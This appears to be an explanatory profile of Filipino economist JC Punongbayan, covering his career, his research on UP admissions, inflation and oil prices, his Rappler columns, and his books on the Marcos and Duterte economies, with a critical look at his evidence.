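# JC Punongbayan: economist at the University of the Philippines and Rappler columnist

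## Who is JC Punongbayan, and how did he become an economist?

Jan Carlo B. Punongbayan, who writes as JC Punongbayan, is a Filipino economist and columnist. He is an associate professor at the University of the Philippines School of Economics (UPSE), on the national university's flagship campus in Diliman, Quezon City. He has written commentary for Rappler, a Philippine online news site, since 2013. He has also written two books for general readers. *False Nostalgia* (2023) disputes the belief that the country enjoyed a "golden age" under Ferdinand Marcos Sr., president from 1965 to 1986, and *Twin Plagues* (2026) covers the economy during Rodrigo Duterte's presidency and the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2018 he co-founded Usapang Econ (roughly, "econ talk"), an economics website, and he co-hosts its podcast.

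His readers include people outside economics. JCI Philippines, a civic organisation that later gave him an award, credited him with influencing students, ordinary citizens and policymakers, and noted that he gives talks to labor unions, business associations and political parties. Award citations tend to be flattering, and this one gives no readership figures. He also spent a year at the National Economic and Development Authority (NEDA), which was then the state's economic planning agency.

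### Three degrees, three theses

He earned all his degrees at UPSE: a bachelor's in 2009, a master's in 2013 and a doctorate in 2021. He finished his bachelor's summa cum laude and, according to Rappler, as valedictorian. The curriculum vitae on his website (Punongbayan, 2025) lists the thesis and adviser for each degree.

Punongbayan's undergraduate thesis, written under Emmanuel F. Esguerra, was about public elementary schools in the island province of Palawan. It won the school's prize for best undergraduate thesis, and the *Philippine Review of Economics* published it the same year. *School inputs and student performance in public elementary schools in Palawan* (Punongbayan, 2009) examines which schools gain most from a given resource, whereas most studies of school spending examine which resource raises test results most. Quantile regression suits this question better than ordinary least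 squares, the standard regression technique. Ordinary least squares estimates how results change on average, while quantile regression estimates the relation separately at different points in the distribution of results, so it can show whether weak and strong schools respond differently.

In Palawan, better pupil-teacher and pupil-toilet ratios seemed to help high-performing schools most, while low-performing schools seemed to gain most from smaller classes, more rooms per pupil, guidance counselors and science laboratories. These are associations in one province, and some of the apparent benefit may come from whatever led officials to equip one school before another. Much of Punongbayan's later work on education also examines who gains from a policy, rather than the average gain.

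His master's thesis, written under Joseph J. Capuno, examined how the supply of Filipino nurses responds over time to sudden changes in demand abroad. Karl Robert L. Jandoc advised his doctoral dissertation, *Essays in market design and college admissions*. Market design is the branch of economics that studies rules for allocating places or goods when prices do not allocate them.

Esguerra also sat on the doctoral committee, as did Emmanuel S. de Dios. Punongbayan assisted de Dios in an economic history course in 2017–18, interviewed him at length for a journal in 2024, and published a paper with him in 2026 on the lasting damage from the country's 1980s debt crisis.

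### Government offices and the classroom

He did not go straight from one degree to the next. After college he spent two months as a business analyst at a consulting firm, then half a year as a junior research assistant at an institute studying inequality and poverty. The main posts after that, from the CV and from the UP School of Economics, were these:

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| April 2012 – July 2013 | Economist, Securities and Exchange Commission |
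| July 2013 – June 2014 | Research assistant, World Bank office in Manila |
| June 2014 – July 2015 | Head executive assistant, NEDA |
| August 2016 – April 2017 | Consultant, office of the chairman, Philippine Competition Commission |
| May 2018 – April 2019 | Research coordinator, Far Eastern University Public Policy Center |
| Late 2013 – 2021, in separate semesters | Teaching fellow and senior lecturer, UPSE |
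| 1 February 2022 – 11 May 2026 | Assistant professor, UPSE |
| Since 12 May 2026 | Associate professor, UPSE |

Biographies from before May 2026, including Punongbayan's own, still have him as an assistant professor.

Several of these jobs were connected to the economist Arsenio Balisacan. In early 2013, when Balisacan headed NEDA, Punongbayan did research for him on a poverty index that counts several kinds of deprivation. In 2014, the two drafted an unpublished paper on the resurgence of the Philippine economy. Balisacan was also the chairman whose office Punongbayan worked in at the Competition Commission.

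Some of this early work led to research. At the World Bank, he contributed to a 2014 study of foreign ownership limits in Southeast Asia. In a UPSE discussion paper ten years later, he and other economists criticized the evidence for lifting such limits from the Philippine constitution. His research job at an energy policy program in 2015 and 2016 contributed to a journal article, *The role of power prices in structural transformation* (Ravago, Brucal, Roumasset and Punongbayan, 2019). The four compared 33 countries between 1980 and 2014, and 16 Philippine regions from 1990. Where electricity cost more, industry's share of the economy peaked lower and at a lower income per person, then fell more steeply. They argued that Philippine manufacturing had shifted towards activities that use less power and more labor, while power-intensive industries grew faster in Indonesia, where electricity was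 cheap.

At UPSE he teaches macroeconomics, from the introductory course up to graduate theory, as well as intermediate microeconomics and the undergraduate seminar. He also teaches two special-topics courses, one on the Philippine economy of the 1970s and 1980s and the other on causal inference, the methods economists use to separate causes from correlations. He directed graduate admissions and fellowships from February 2022 to January 2023, then the school's finances until February 2024, and he is director for undergraduate studies for calendar year 2026.

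### Who gets into the University of the Philippines

His research covers inflation, microfinance and economic history, but his training shows most clearly in his work on college admissions. Admission to the University of the Philippines (UP) is well suited to market design. UP's admissions pages describe entry as highly competitive, and a 2017 law makes tuition free, so the university must allocate places by some rule other than price.

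The rule is a predicted grade. Applicants sit the UP College Admission Test, or UPCAT, which covers language proficiency, reading comprehension, science and mathematics. The university combines the scores with school grades from Grades 8 to 11 to get a University Predicted Grade, and ranks applicants by it. According to Iskomunidad's *UP College Admission Test*, a page on a Diliman campus wiki, the approximate weights are:

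predicted grade = 0.4 × high school grades + 0.6 × exam score

The idea goes back to Romeo Manlapaz, a UP mathematics professor who in 1976 used multiple regression to set the weights. The method measures how closely earlier students' college results followed their school grades and exam scores, and weights each accordingly.

UP is also the national university, and its admissions policy, the Excellence-Equity Admissions System, has a second purpose besides prediction. UP's regents approved the policy in 1997 and revised it in 2006. UP Diliman says it is meant to bring wider geographic spread and more socioeconomic equity among students, alongside high academic standards. In practice, the university also considers socioeconomic and geographic factors.

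The two aims conflict when a measure that helps predict college performance also favors applicants from better-equipped schools. One critic in the Philippine Collegian, the Diliman student newspaper, complained that the UPCAT leans towards science and mathematics that many schools lack the money and facilities to teach. Dropping such an exam may leave a university knowing less about who will do well, but keeping it means turning away able students because of what their schools lacked.

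The weights on grades and the exam can decide which of two applicants ranks higher. In an invented example where 0 is average and 1 is well above average, an applicant from a provincial public school scores 1.0 for grades and 0.2 for the exam, while one from a science high school in Manila scores 0.5 and 1.0. If grades count for 40 percent and the exam for 60, the Manila student leads, 0.80 to 0.52. If grades count for 70 percent and the exam for 30, the provincial student leads, 0.76 to 0.65.

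In *Balancing excellence and equity in predictive college admissions* (*Education Economics*, 2025; online 2024), Punongbayan tested the actual admission weights on a new panel dataset from UP. He found that high school grades predict performance at the university better than the entrance exam does, and that exam scores reflect applicants' backgrounds. He then simulated admissions with a smaller weight on the exam. Qualification rates rose for students from public and private schools, but fell for students from Metro Manila and from science high schools, which select their own pupils.

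If he is right, excellence and equity conflict less at UP than they seem to, because grades are both the better predictor and the fairer measure. UP could then improve on both counts by relying more on grades. Poor students would gain from the change, but so would private school students. The clearest losers would be graduates of selective public schools.

Caution is warranted because college grades exist only for applicants who enrolled, and it is hard to judge an admissions formula using only students it has already selected. An exam can look like a weak predictor among them partly because the low scorers are missing. Schools could also start marking more generously once grades counted for more, which a simulation on past applicants would not capture. College grades are themselves an imperfect measure, and Punongbayan later won a grant to study grade inflation at UP.

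The pandemic allowed a rough real-world comparison. UP could not hold the exam for the 2022–23 academic year, and the University of the Philippines' *UP explains the current admissions system* describes the replacement, a model that related 90,000 past applicants' subject-by-subject school records to their later college performance. The Collegian reported that private school qualifiers still outnumbered public school ones over three years of admissions without the exam. This does not refute the simulations, because he estimated the chances of qualifying within each type of school, while raw totals depend on who applies, and because UP's substitute was a new model rather than the old formula with different weights. But it does suggest that removing an exam is not enough to bring in the students the equity policy is meant to help.

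He has both studied UP's admissions policy and worked on it. In 2020, he helped propose weights for scoring the UP College of Law's entrance exam. From September 2023 to January 2024, he sat on UP's Admissions Evaluation Committee, and he co-wrote its technical report recommending changes to the university's admissions process.

A later paper complicates the case for grades. Since a school reform took full effect in 2016, Filipino students have spent two extra years in senior high school, where most choose a strand such as business, humanities or STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Universities often admit them to degrees their strand did not prepare them for. In *Is there a grade penalty for high school track and college degree mismatches?*, Punongbayan and Arapoc (2025) examined whether these students get lower grades. Their data covered about 5,000 students who entered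 UP Diliman in 2020 and 2021, of whom 1,340 had not taken the strand best suited to their degree.

A plain comparison of grades would mislead, because mismatched students may differ from the others in ability, family income or the quality of their schools. The two economists therefore used propensity score matching. They estimated each student's probability of being mismatched from characteristics in the records, then compared mismatched students with well-matched ones who had had a similar probability. One quantity they were after was

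E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1]

where D = 1 marks a mismatched student, Y(1) is the grade that student earned, and Y(0) is the grade the same student would have earned with the right strand. Nobody can observe Y(0), so the grades of similar, well-matched students stand in for it.

They found no grade penalty in most degree programs, but in science and engineering they found one for students who had not taken the STEM strand. That group is small, with 220 students, 145 of them from the business strand. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the records, and the researchers relied partly on their own judgment to decide which strand suited which degree. Still, the result is plausible, and it is relevant to the earlier paper. A high average from a business strand is a poor guide to whether a student can cope with engineering calculus, and an admissions rule that relied more on grades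 would need some way of checking this.

### Awards

His best-known honor is The Outstanding Young Men (TOYM) award for economics, which he received for 2023. JCI Philippines has run the awards since 1953, and UP Diliman's *UPD economics faculty named among TOYM 2023* gives the eligible ages as 18 to 40. The organisers announced the ten recipients on 12 March 2024, so some accounts date his award to 2024. Punongbayan dedicated it to the friends, colleagues and mentors who had inspired him "to share the insights of economics far and wide".

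As a student, he also won UPSE's José Encarnación Jr. Award for Excellence in Economics in 2009. In December 2024, a Central Luzon media awards body gave him the Inkwell of Change Award for *False Nostalgia*. He held a UP Diliman Centennial professorial chair in the 2024 and 2025 cycles and has twice been a visiting fellow at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research center in Singapore. The school's page also lists him as a nominee for the National Academy of Science and Technology's outstanding young scientist award for 2026.

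## What does he argue in his Rappler columns?

Punongbayan's columns mostly argue that Philippine governments claim more economic success than the figures support, and that bad governance explains much of the gap. He began contributing to Rappler in August 2013 and became a regular columnist in September 2016, a few months after Duterte took office. By late 2023 the column was labeled "In This Economy". Rappler's *About JC Punongbayan* describes it as weekly.

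In a typical column he compares an official's statement or a congressional proposal with public data, such as the central bank's figures on foreign investment, and defines the terms he uses. He often compares the Philippine economy with those of neighboring countries, above all Vietnam, or with the economy under Marcos Sr., the subject of a March 2016 article. Usapang Econ, which he edits, offers similar explanations. He also writes for Fulcrum, a commentary site run by the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute. The *South China Morning Post* republished his Fulcrum piece on the country's dependence on cars.

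### The Maharlika Investment Fund

In November 2022, seven members of the House of Representatives proposed the Philippines' first sovereign wealth fund. They included the president's son, Sandro Marcos, and cousin, Speaker Martin Romualdez, according to CSIS's *Unpacking the Philippines' New Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The case for the fund was reasonable, because the country expected to become too rich for some kinds of aid by 2025 and wanted another way to pay for infrastructure, according to RSIS's *The Philippine Maharlika Investment Fund* (2023). The House passed the bill 279 to 6.

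On 6 June 2023, after both chambers had passed the Maharlika Investment Fund bill, Punongbayan and 20 other UPSE economists published a paper opposing it, *Maharlika Investment Fund* (Abrenica, Adorna and colleagues, 2023). He then explained the paper's six objections in a Rappler column.

His most serious objection to the Maharlika fund was about where the money would come from. A sovereign wealth fund normally invests a surplus, often from oil, but the Philippines had none. Its budget deficit had reached P1.6 trillion in 2022, and its current account deficit was the largest since at least 2005, so the country was borrowing more from abroad. The fund would therefore take capital from two state banks, Land Bank and the Development Bank of the Philippines, along with the central bank's net profits for at least two years. Punongbayan warned that the banks would have less to lend to farmers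 and might fall below the capital that regulators required. The central bank was itself trying to build up P200 billion in capital, while Maharlika's authorized capital was P500 billion.

He also objected that the president would appoint every member of the fund's board, including the "independent" ones. As warnings, he cited Malaysia's 1MDB fund, from which $4.5 billion went to offshore accounts and shell companies, and the "behest loans" that Philippine government banks made to Marcos Sr.'s cronies. The paper also raised the problem of moral hazard, which a Rappler news report explained as the risk that managers may gamble if they expect taxpayers to cover the losses.

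Punongbayan's objection about timing is weaker. He noted that the world's sovereign wealth funds had lost $2.2 trillion in assets during 2022, but one bad year is little evidence against a fund meant to last for decades, and low prices can be a good time to start buying.

CoverStory reported that more than 100 economists, former officials and others had signed a statement against the bill in December 2022, and that business groups had followed in January. A Rappler columnist likened the UPSE paper to the school's 1984 report on the economic crisis under Marcos Sr. In the paper, the economists did not ask the president to withhold his signature, which they thought he was unlikely to do, but Punongbayan suggested a veto in his column. Marcos launched the fund in July 2023, according to Asiamoney's *New Philippines sovereign wealth fund aims high but divides opinion*.

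In another Rappler column, Punongbayan reported that Land Bank and the Development Bank, which had put P50 billion and P25 billion into the fund, asked the central bank in October for relief from its capital rules. Marcos suspended the fund's implementation the same month, and the Development Bank asked for its money back. This evidence supports the objection about capital fairly well.

The column also cited a report by the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), a regional body in Singapore that monitors economies, as an example of foreigners "sounding the alarm". AMRO's assessment was milder. It warned about governance and possible losses at the banks, but considered the banks' contributions small compared with the money they had to invest, and thought the fund could succeed if professionals ran it. Punongbayan reported this optimism near the end of the column.

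### Was it supply or demand?

Officials were also arguing about interest rates that October. Balisacan, Punongbayan's former boss and by then Marcos's planning secretary, opposed another increase. Central bank governor Eli Remolona would not rule one out, and on 26 October the bank raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point.

The dispute was partly about why prices were rising. Higher interest rates restrain spending but do not increase the supply of rice or oil. In *Decomposing Philippine inflation into its supply and demand components*, Punongbayan (2024) tried to measure the effects of supply and demand separately, using a method that Adam Shapiro developed at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

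He divided household spending into 12 categories, such as food, transport and health. For each one, he predicted the current quarter's price and quantity from the previous four quarters, then looked at how far the actual figures missed the prediction. If price and quantity both came in higher than predicted, or both lower, he labeled that category's inflation as demand-driven. If they missed in opposite directions, he labeled it supply-driven. Total inflation is then

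inflation = Σ (spending share × price rise, supply categories) + Σ (spending share × price rise, demand categories)

Suppose food makes up 40 percent of spending and restaurants make up 10 percent. Food prices rise 10 percent while people buy less than predicted, and restaurant prices rise 6 percent while people eat out more than predicted. If other prices stay flat, inflation is 4.6 percent, with 4.0 points from supply (food) and 0.6 from demand (restaurants).

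The method, applied to Philippine data starting in 2001, attributes most of the 2022 surge in inflation to supply. Inflation rose from 3 percent in January 2022 to 8.7 percent a year later, and the gap between the supply and demand components was the widest in the series. The supply component also jumped in 2008 and 2018, when oil and rice prices rose. Government decisions can contribute to supply-driven inflation. Punongbayan attributed shortages of sugar and onions in 2022 partly to late importing by Marcos, who was then his own agriculture secretary. The research is useful for the columns because it separates inflation the central bank can restrain from inflation that other parts of government might have prevented.

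The split is best treated as approximate, because each category counts entirely as supply or entirely as demand in a given quarter, and Shapiro had 136 categories for the United States while Punongbayan had 12. The results can also change sharply between quarters. In the second quarter of 2018, about 91 percent of inflation came from stronger demand, but in the next quarter nearly 70 percent came from weaker supply. He did not explain the burst of demand. The supply results are more dependable than the demand results. When he varied the method, the new supply estimates had correlations of 0.69 to 0.97 with the originals, compared with 0.43 to 0.92 for demand.

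AMRO, using a related method, also found that supply dominated in 2022, accounting for about 60 percent of inflation against 22 percent for demand. But for 2023, the period that mattered to the October dispute, it attributed 43 percent to demand and 33 percent to supply. Remolona feared that a supply shock would feed into wages and expectations and so outlast its cause, a concern that did not depend on demand having started the problem. Punongbayan's method cannot show whether this happened, and he left these second-round effects for further study.

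### The "wait-and-see economy"

In his January 2026 Rappler column *Welcome to the wait-and-see economy*, Punongbayan asked why the corruption scandal over flood-control projects that broke in 2025 had not brought larger protests. He answered that most working Filipinos' incomes were safe. Forecasters still expected growth of about 5 percent, and the central bank held more than $110 billion in reserves. He considered shortages of foreign currency typical of countries where bad government leads to sustained mass protest, such as Sri Lanka in 2022 and the Philippines before the 1986 revolution.

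This explanation is incomplete. The column opens with recent youth protests in Nepal, Indonesia and Madagascar, but he doesn't show that any of those countries had run out of foreign currency.

His argument about growth is better supported. When the government cut back on suspect public works, growth slowed to 4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and he concluded that corrupt construction had propped up earlier growth. He still called the cutback a "much-needed course-correction". Under Benigno Aquino III, president from 2010 to 2016, growth rose above 6 percent after a similar cutback, once investors regained confidence. He doubted that Marcos would repeat that recovery. Foreign direct investment had fallen 25 percent in the first ten months of 2025, and investors, like voters, were waiting to see whether anyone powerful would be prosecuted.

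Foreign investment was also at issue in the debate over the constitution, which limits foreign ownership in parts of the economy. Supporters of lifting the limits expect more capital to come in. The title of the 2024 paper Punongbayan co-wrote in reply, as listed by the UP School of Economics, begins "How to change a constitution by hand-waving" and goes on to mock the "unbearable lightness" of the evidence. But in the January column, he credits foreign capital with much of Vietnam's growth and calls it a quick way to create decent jobs. He thinks weak rule of law is what keeps investors away, and a constitutional amendment would not fix that. The ownership limits could be holding investment back too.

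The growth forecasts in the column soon looked too high. AMRO (2026) reported growth of 2.8 percent in the first quarter, the third slowdown in a row. Fuel prices didn't surge until March, so they can explain only part of the slowdown.

### Oil, fuel taxes and stagflation

The fuel shock came from the war involving Iran. The Philippines gets almost 90 percent of its oil from the Middle East, according to the Dutch bank ING. In *Oil price pass-through in the Philippines*, Punongbayan (2026) estimated how much of a rise in world oil prices reaches consumers. He dated the paper 27 March, in the middle of the crisis, and acknowledged using generative AI to help with it.

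He used monthly Metro Manila pump prices going back to 2000 and a statistical model in which oil prices can affect fuel prices immediately, and fuel prices can then affect consumer prices. In this model, if annual oil price growth rises by 10 percentage points, gasoline price growth rises by about 4.9 points within a year and diesel price growth by 6.6. Overall inflation responds more slowly, rising by about 0.4 points after a year and 0.65 after three. His one-year figure implies almost the same effect as ING's estimate that a 20 percent rise in oil prices could add up to 0.8 points to inflation.

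Most of the long-run effect comes from outside the gas station. Transport fuel makes up only 4.01 percent of the consumer price basket, so in the gasoline version of the model its direct contribution is small:

0.0401 × 0.464 ≈ 0.019

Here 0.464 is the share of an oil price change that reaches gasoline prices after three years. The corresponding figure for all consumer prices is 0.066, of which 0.048, or about 72 percent, comes from items other than gasoline. Freight, fares and food are likely routes, but the model does not separate them. The size of the non-gasoline portion is uncertain, because it nearly vanished when he ran the same kind of model on month-to-month changes, then partly returned when he used a more flexible method. The model also does not distinguish oil price changes caused by war from those caused by a boom in world demand, so its figures are average associations and may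 not fit this particular shock.

The paper is relevant to a debate from the same month over suspending the excise tax on fuel. Manila Bulletin's *UA&P economist* (2026) reported that Cid Terosa, of the University of Asia and the Pacific, backed a suspension and estimated that it could take up to 0.38 points off inflation. Punongbayan wrote a policy note on who would benefit. His oil paper suggests that a suspension would make fuel cheaper but leave its price more exposed to swings in oil prices. The tax is a fixed amount per liter, P10 for gasoline and P6 for diesel, so it dampens percentage changes in the pump price. If the untaxed cost of a liter of gasoline rises from P40 to P60, the pump price rises 50 percent without the tax but 40 percent with it, from P50 to P70.

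Manila Bulletin reported in *Oil crisis batters poor Filipinos, threatens inflation, growth* (2026) that the shock was hitting the poorest households hardest, partly through food prices. A tax cut immediately helps people who buy fuel, but a household without a vehicle gains only if fares and food prices also fall.

By autumn the economy had both slow growth and high inflation, a combination known as stagflation. Ayeng (2026), in *MAP chief*, reported third-quarter growth of 2.1 percent and October inflation of 7.8 percent. Stagflation is difficult for a central bank to manage because raising interest rates to slow inflation can weaken growth further. Punongbayan addressed how to spot it in *Detecting stagflationary stress in emerging economies*, a 2026 discussion paper listed by the UP School of Economics.

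The government had played down the risk of stagflation. Finance Secretary Frederick Go blamed the slump on the war and on infrastructure delays after the flood-control scandal, and expected growth to return to around 5.5 percent once the conflict ended, according to Jiao and Calonzo (2026) in *Philippines Downplays Stagflation Risk, Will Boost Spending*. In *Wrong diagnosis and policies won't fix PH stagflation*, IBON, a research group critical of the government, blamed deeper weaknesses in farming and manufacturing and warned that spending restraint would worsen the slump. Punongbayan took a position between these two in his January column. He blamed the scandal, as Go did, but thought the growth before it had been partly false, which makes a quick return to 5.5 percent less likely.

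### Twin Plagues

*Twin Plagues* (2026) applies the columns' argument about governance to Duterte's whole term, from 2016 to 2022. Punongbayan disputes the belief that Duterte managed the economy well. He argues that weak governance had already damaged the economy before Covid-19, and that the pandemic exposed and worsened the damage, leading to the country's worst postwar recession and the deepest contraction in Southeast Asia.

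The book has one part on the years before the pandemic and another on the pandemic. Punongbayan compares Duterte to a virus that entered the country's institutions and replicated. The Diarist's *Twin Plagues*, a warm review that calls the book a form of self-therapy, recounts much of his evidence. Duterte claimed there were 3 to 4 million drug users, but the Dangerous Drugs Board counted 1.8 million. By the book's figures, the drug war orphaned 18,000 children, and the country lost $434 million in American development aid as the deaths mounted. The closure of the broadcaster ABS-CBN eliminated 11,000 jobs. During the pandemic, Pharmally, a company with P625,000 in capital, won large government contracts for protective equipment and made P265 million in profit in 2020.

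These are serious failures, but they aren't all evidence of the same thing. The Pharmally contracts are evidence of misgovernment, but they do little to explain why output fell so far. To show that Duterte "wrecked" the economy, Punongbayan needs an estimate of how it would have done in the same pandemic under a competent government. He knows this problem well, since he co-wrote a 2025 reference chapter on counterfactuals in economics. Comparisons with Vietnam help, since the Philippines at one point had 161 times as many Covid cases, but the two countries differed in more than their leaders.

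In an earlier, more measured account, *Much a Duterte about nothing*, Punongbayan (2024) accepted that the administration had in some ways kept up the momentum it inherited, before growth slowed, inflation rose and foreign investment declined. His own research complicates the point about inflation, because oil prices, which Duterte did not set, helped cause the 2018 surge. The shortage of government rice that year is easier to blame on Duterte's administration.

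Early responses to the book included little criticism. A columnist in The Manila Times (2026), who has published five books with the same publisher, wrote favorably about it, largely repeating the publisher's description.

### His politics

Punongbayan openly criticizes both Duterte and Marcos Jr., whose families have since become rivals. He accuses Marcos of spending much of his presidency restoring the family name. He is kinder to Aquino, under whom he worked at NEDA, though *Twin Plagues* lists the pork barrel scandal of Aquino's term alongside those of earlier presidents. The guest speaker announced for the book's launch in August 2026 was Leila de Lima, an opposition politician whom Duterte's government had jailed.

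His economic views are fairly conventional. He wants an independent central bank, foreign investment, careful public spending and more money for schools and health. To the extent that the columns are partisan, it is because he so often traces economic trouble to a president's character.

Punongbayan was also an economics consultant to Representative Wilbert Lee from October 2022 to September 2023, according to his CV. Lee represented AGRI, a party-list group, which competes for House seats set aside for parties rather than districts. While Punongbayan held the post, the House voted on Maharlika and he published his June 2023 column against the fund. The note below the column gave his university position and said that his views were independent of his affiliations, but it did not mention the consultancy.

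## What does False Nostalgia argue, and how well does it hold up?

In *False Nostalgia*, Punongbayan argues that the economy under Marcos Sr. grew for some years on borrowed money and then collapsed, harming Filipinos for decades. The book began as a March 2016 article for Rappler, which he wrote with Kevin Mandrilla, a master's student at UP's Asian Center. Ferdinand Marcos Jr. was then running for vice president, and some Filipinos were saying that the economy had boomed and life had been easier under his father. The two students responded with five graphs on incomes, neighboring countries, debt, manufacturing and underemployment. Punongbayan later wrote that he had taken little interest in economic history until then.

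Punongbayan spent nearly seven years researching *False Nostalgia*. During that time he also co-wrote *Martial law and the Philippine economy* (de Dios, Gochoco-Bautista and Punongbayan, 2021), a survey of the period. Ateneo de Manila University Press published *False Nostalgia* on 24 February 2023, the eve of the anniversary of the 1986 uprising that removed Marcos Sr., whose son was by then president. Marcos Jr. had won 59 percent of the vote in 2022 with a campaign built around the "golden age" myth, according to Teehankee's *Beyond Nostalgia* (2023). Rappler reported that Punongbayan conceded at the launch that some might think the book came too late.

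### Forty-three claims

Punongbayan's *False Nostalgia* (2023) takes on 43 claims in 18 chapters. Each chapter opens with claims from social media and a quick rebuttal, then discusses the subject at length using data and earlier studies. Some of the claims are absurd. In one YouTube video, Marcos inherits gold from the national hero José Rizal and founds the World Bank with him, although Rizal died in 1896 and Marcos was born in 1917. Punongbayan uses others to introduce larger topics. For example, the false story that Marcos introduced tilapia to the Philippines leads to a discussion of farming.

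Facts like these quickly settle many of the claims. The Philippines was not the richest country in Asia, since Singapore's income per person was already 4.2 times as high in 1968, according to VERA Files, a fact-checking group. But a defender of Marcos can concede the claims about the gold, the tilapia and the ranking and still think the economy did well, so the book's case depends more on growth, debt and poverty.

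Punongbayan also tries to explain why people believe the myth. In his launch-day article for Rappler, he put much of the blame on social media algorithms and on a school reform that took Philippine history out of high school. He added that the Marcos family had spent decades repairing its image.

Opinion polls suggest that the nostalgia is older than social media. In *They Never Left*, Tigno, Ducanes and colleagues (2024) examined surveys from the years after Marcos fell and found that a generally positive view of him had formed early, across ages, education levels and ethnic groups. Punongbayan (2025) accepted this in a later conference paper, *Reclaiming the Past*, citing their finding that the positive view was widespread by the mid-1990s and tracing the problem to failures after 1986. The country set up no truth commission, was slow to change its history curriculum, and still has no finished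 Martial Law museum. He also criticized scholars, because most of their research came after the online campaign was well under way. These failures explain the nostalgia better than algorithms alone, but they don't fully explain why people who had lived through the recession of the 1980s came to remember Marcos kindly.

### Growth, debt and the crash

The economy did grow quickly for part of Martial Law. Growth averaged 5.98 percent a year from 1972 to 1980 and came close to 9 percent in both 1973 and 1976. Marcos's defenders add that the debt was manageable until August 1983, when the assassination of opposition leader Benigno "Ninoy" Aquino Jr. alarmed foreign lenders. Gerardo Sicat, Marcos's chief economic planner until 1981, makes the fullest scholarly version of this case in *The Economic Legacy of Marcos* (2011). He argues that the country could service its debt in normal times and that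 the assassination turned "a lingering but worsening debt problem" into a crisis.

Neighboring countries grew faster over the same years. Maria Socorro Gochoco-Bautista, one of Punongbayan's co-authors, gave the averages in an interview that the UP School of Economics (2018) excerpted: 7.15 percent in Thailand, 7.49 in Indonesia, 8.11 in Malaysia and 8.76 in Singapore. Eight years at these rates would make the Philippine economy 59 percent larger and Malaysia's 87 percent larger. Still, growth of 6 percent is respectable, and trailing Malaysia is no disaster. The debt figures are more damaging. Those below come from the 2016 article and from the survey with de Dios, as reported in RPN Radio's *Golden years?*

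| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total external debt | $8.2 billion (1977) | $24.4 billion (1982) |
| Foreign reserves, as a share of external debt | 50 percent (1974) | 3.5 percent (1983) |
| Short-term debt, as a share of foreign reserves | 52.9 percent (1974) | 183.5 percent (1978) |

External debt grew by about 24 percent a year between 1977 and 1982, doubling roughly every three years. The short-term debt was the most dangerous part, because a country has to keep renewing such loans or repay them from its foreign currency reserves. By 1978 the Philippines owed nearly twice as much in short-term debt as it held in reserves, so if lenders had lost confidence, it could have been forced to stop paying even then, five years before Aquino's death. De Dios and his co-authors estimated that another $9.7 billion left the country through capital flight between 1973 and 1986, equal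 to about a third of the external debt outstanding in 1986.

The government suspended debt payments in late 1983. Output fell by more than 7 percent in 1984 and again in 1985, and prices rose by about 50 percent in 1984. Income per person began falling after 1982 and did not return to its 1982 level until 2003. The crash also lowered average growth under Marcos. Income per person grew 1.09 percent a year over his two decades, compared with 3.04 percent over a later twenty years that reached into Duterte's presidency. Over twenty years, those rates raise incomes by about 24 percent and 82 percent, respectively.

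It is harder to say how much of this was Marcos's fault. De Dios, Gochoco-Bautista and Punongbayan blamed "bad luck, bad policy, [and] bad faith". The bad luck included jumps in oil prices in 1974 and 1979 and a panic among lenders after Mexico defaulted. Punongbayan replies, quoting de Dios, that Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia avoided recession in the early 1980s. Indonesia and Malaysia exported oil, so they are poor comparisons for the Philippines, which imported it. Thailand also imported oil, so it is a better comparison, and it supports his argument.

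Others on the left accept that the economy collapsed but dispute the cause. IBON Foundation's *Golden years?* (2021) argues that cronyism and corruption can't fully explain the collapse, and partly blames free-market reforms that began under Martial Law and continued under later presidents.

### Was nobody poor?

One of Punongbayan's chapters is titled "Nobody was poor?", according to a review in Rappler. The literal claim that nobody was poor under Marcos is easy to refute. A more reasonable version is that ordinary Filipinos lived better during his rule than before or after it.

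The poverty figures also count against this, but they vary by source. Punongbayan's launch article says poverty rose from around 50 percent to 60 percent within a few years. Another Rappler article gives 41 percent when Marcos took office and about 59 percent when he fell. Action for Economic Reforms' *The Economic Legacy of Marcos*, which has the same title as Sicat's paper but reaches a different conclusion, gives 44.2 percent for 1985. Starting from 41 percent, poverty rose sharply under Marcos if it ended at 59 percent, but hardly changed in twenty years if it ended at 44 percent.

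Estimates like these can differ because researchers draw the poverty line in different places, or because some count families and others count people. Taking the starting figure from one series and the final figure from another is therefore risky. The same caution applies to Punongbayan's comparison with a present-day rate of about 20 percent.

Evidence about work and food avoids the problem. In the 2016 article, he and Mandrilla reported that underemployment rose from around 10 percent of workers to 33 percent. They considered this more informative than unemployment, since most poor Filipinos had jobs of some kind and many of the unemployed were college graduates from better-off families. In a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, Dohner and Intal described widespread malnutrition in parts of the country, particularly the sugar-growing area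 of Negros. The survey with de Dios also found that wages, adjusted for inflation, had collapsed by the early 1980s.

All this is strong evidence that life was very hard by the end. It shows less about the early 1970s, and some families may have good reason to remember those years as better than what came next. That would help explain the nostalgia, but the earlier borrowing partly caused the later hardship.

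### What the 1980s crisis cost

Punongbayan had argued in Rappler that Marcos "stole" Filipinos' future incomes by pushing the country onto a lower path. In *Debt, Dictatorship, and Decline*, Punongbayan and de Dios (2026) tried to measure the loss, using the synthetic control method to examine whether the debt crisis of the early 1980s did lasting harm to Philippine growth.

The method builds an artificial Philippines out of other countries:

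synthetic GDP = w₁ × (GDP of country 1) + w₂ × (GDP of country 2) + …

The weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, add up to 1. Researchers choose them so that the synthetic country matches the real one as closely as possible before the crisis. They keep the weights fixed and follow both countries afterwards. If the match was good, the gap between the two is an estimate of the loss the crisis caused.

From 1981 to 2019, synthetic GDP was on average 110 percent higher than actual GDP. Punongbayan and de Dios also ran placebo tests, which apply the method where no effect should appear, for instance to a country that had no such crisis. If large gaps appeared there too, the Philippine gap would mean little. They concluded that the tests supported their result.

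The estimate is more convincing as a sign that the Philippines fell far behind than as a measure of the damage Marcos did. A placebo test can show that a gap is unusual without showing what caused it. By 2019, the gap could also include the effects of coup attempts, the power shortages of the early 1990s and the policies of six later presidents. The crisis may have caused some of those troubles, but the method can't separate these from the rest. Foreign shocks also helped cause the crisis, so even a perfect estimate of its cost would overstate the damage due to the dictatorship. And since the method starts from the country's path before the crisis, which borrowing had raised, it may assume a future the Philippines could not have afforded.

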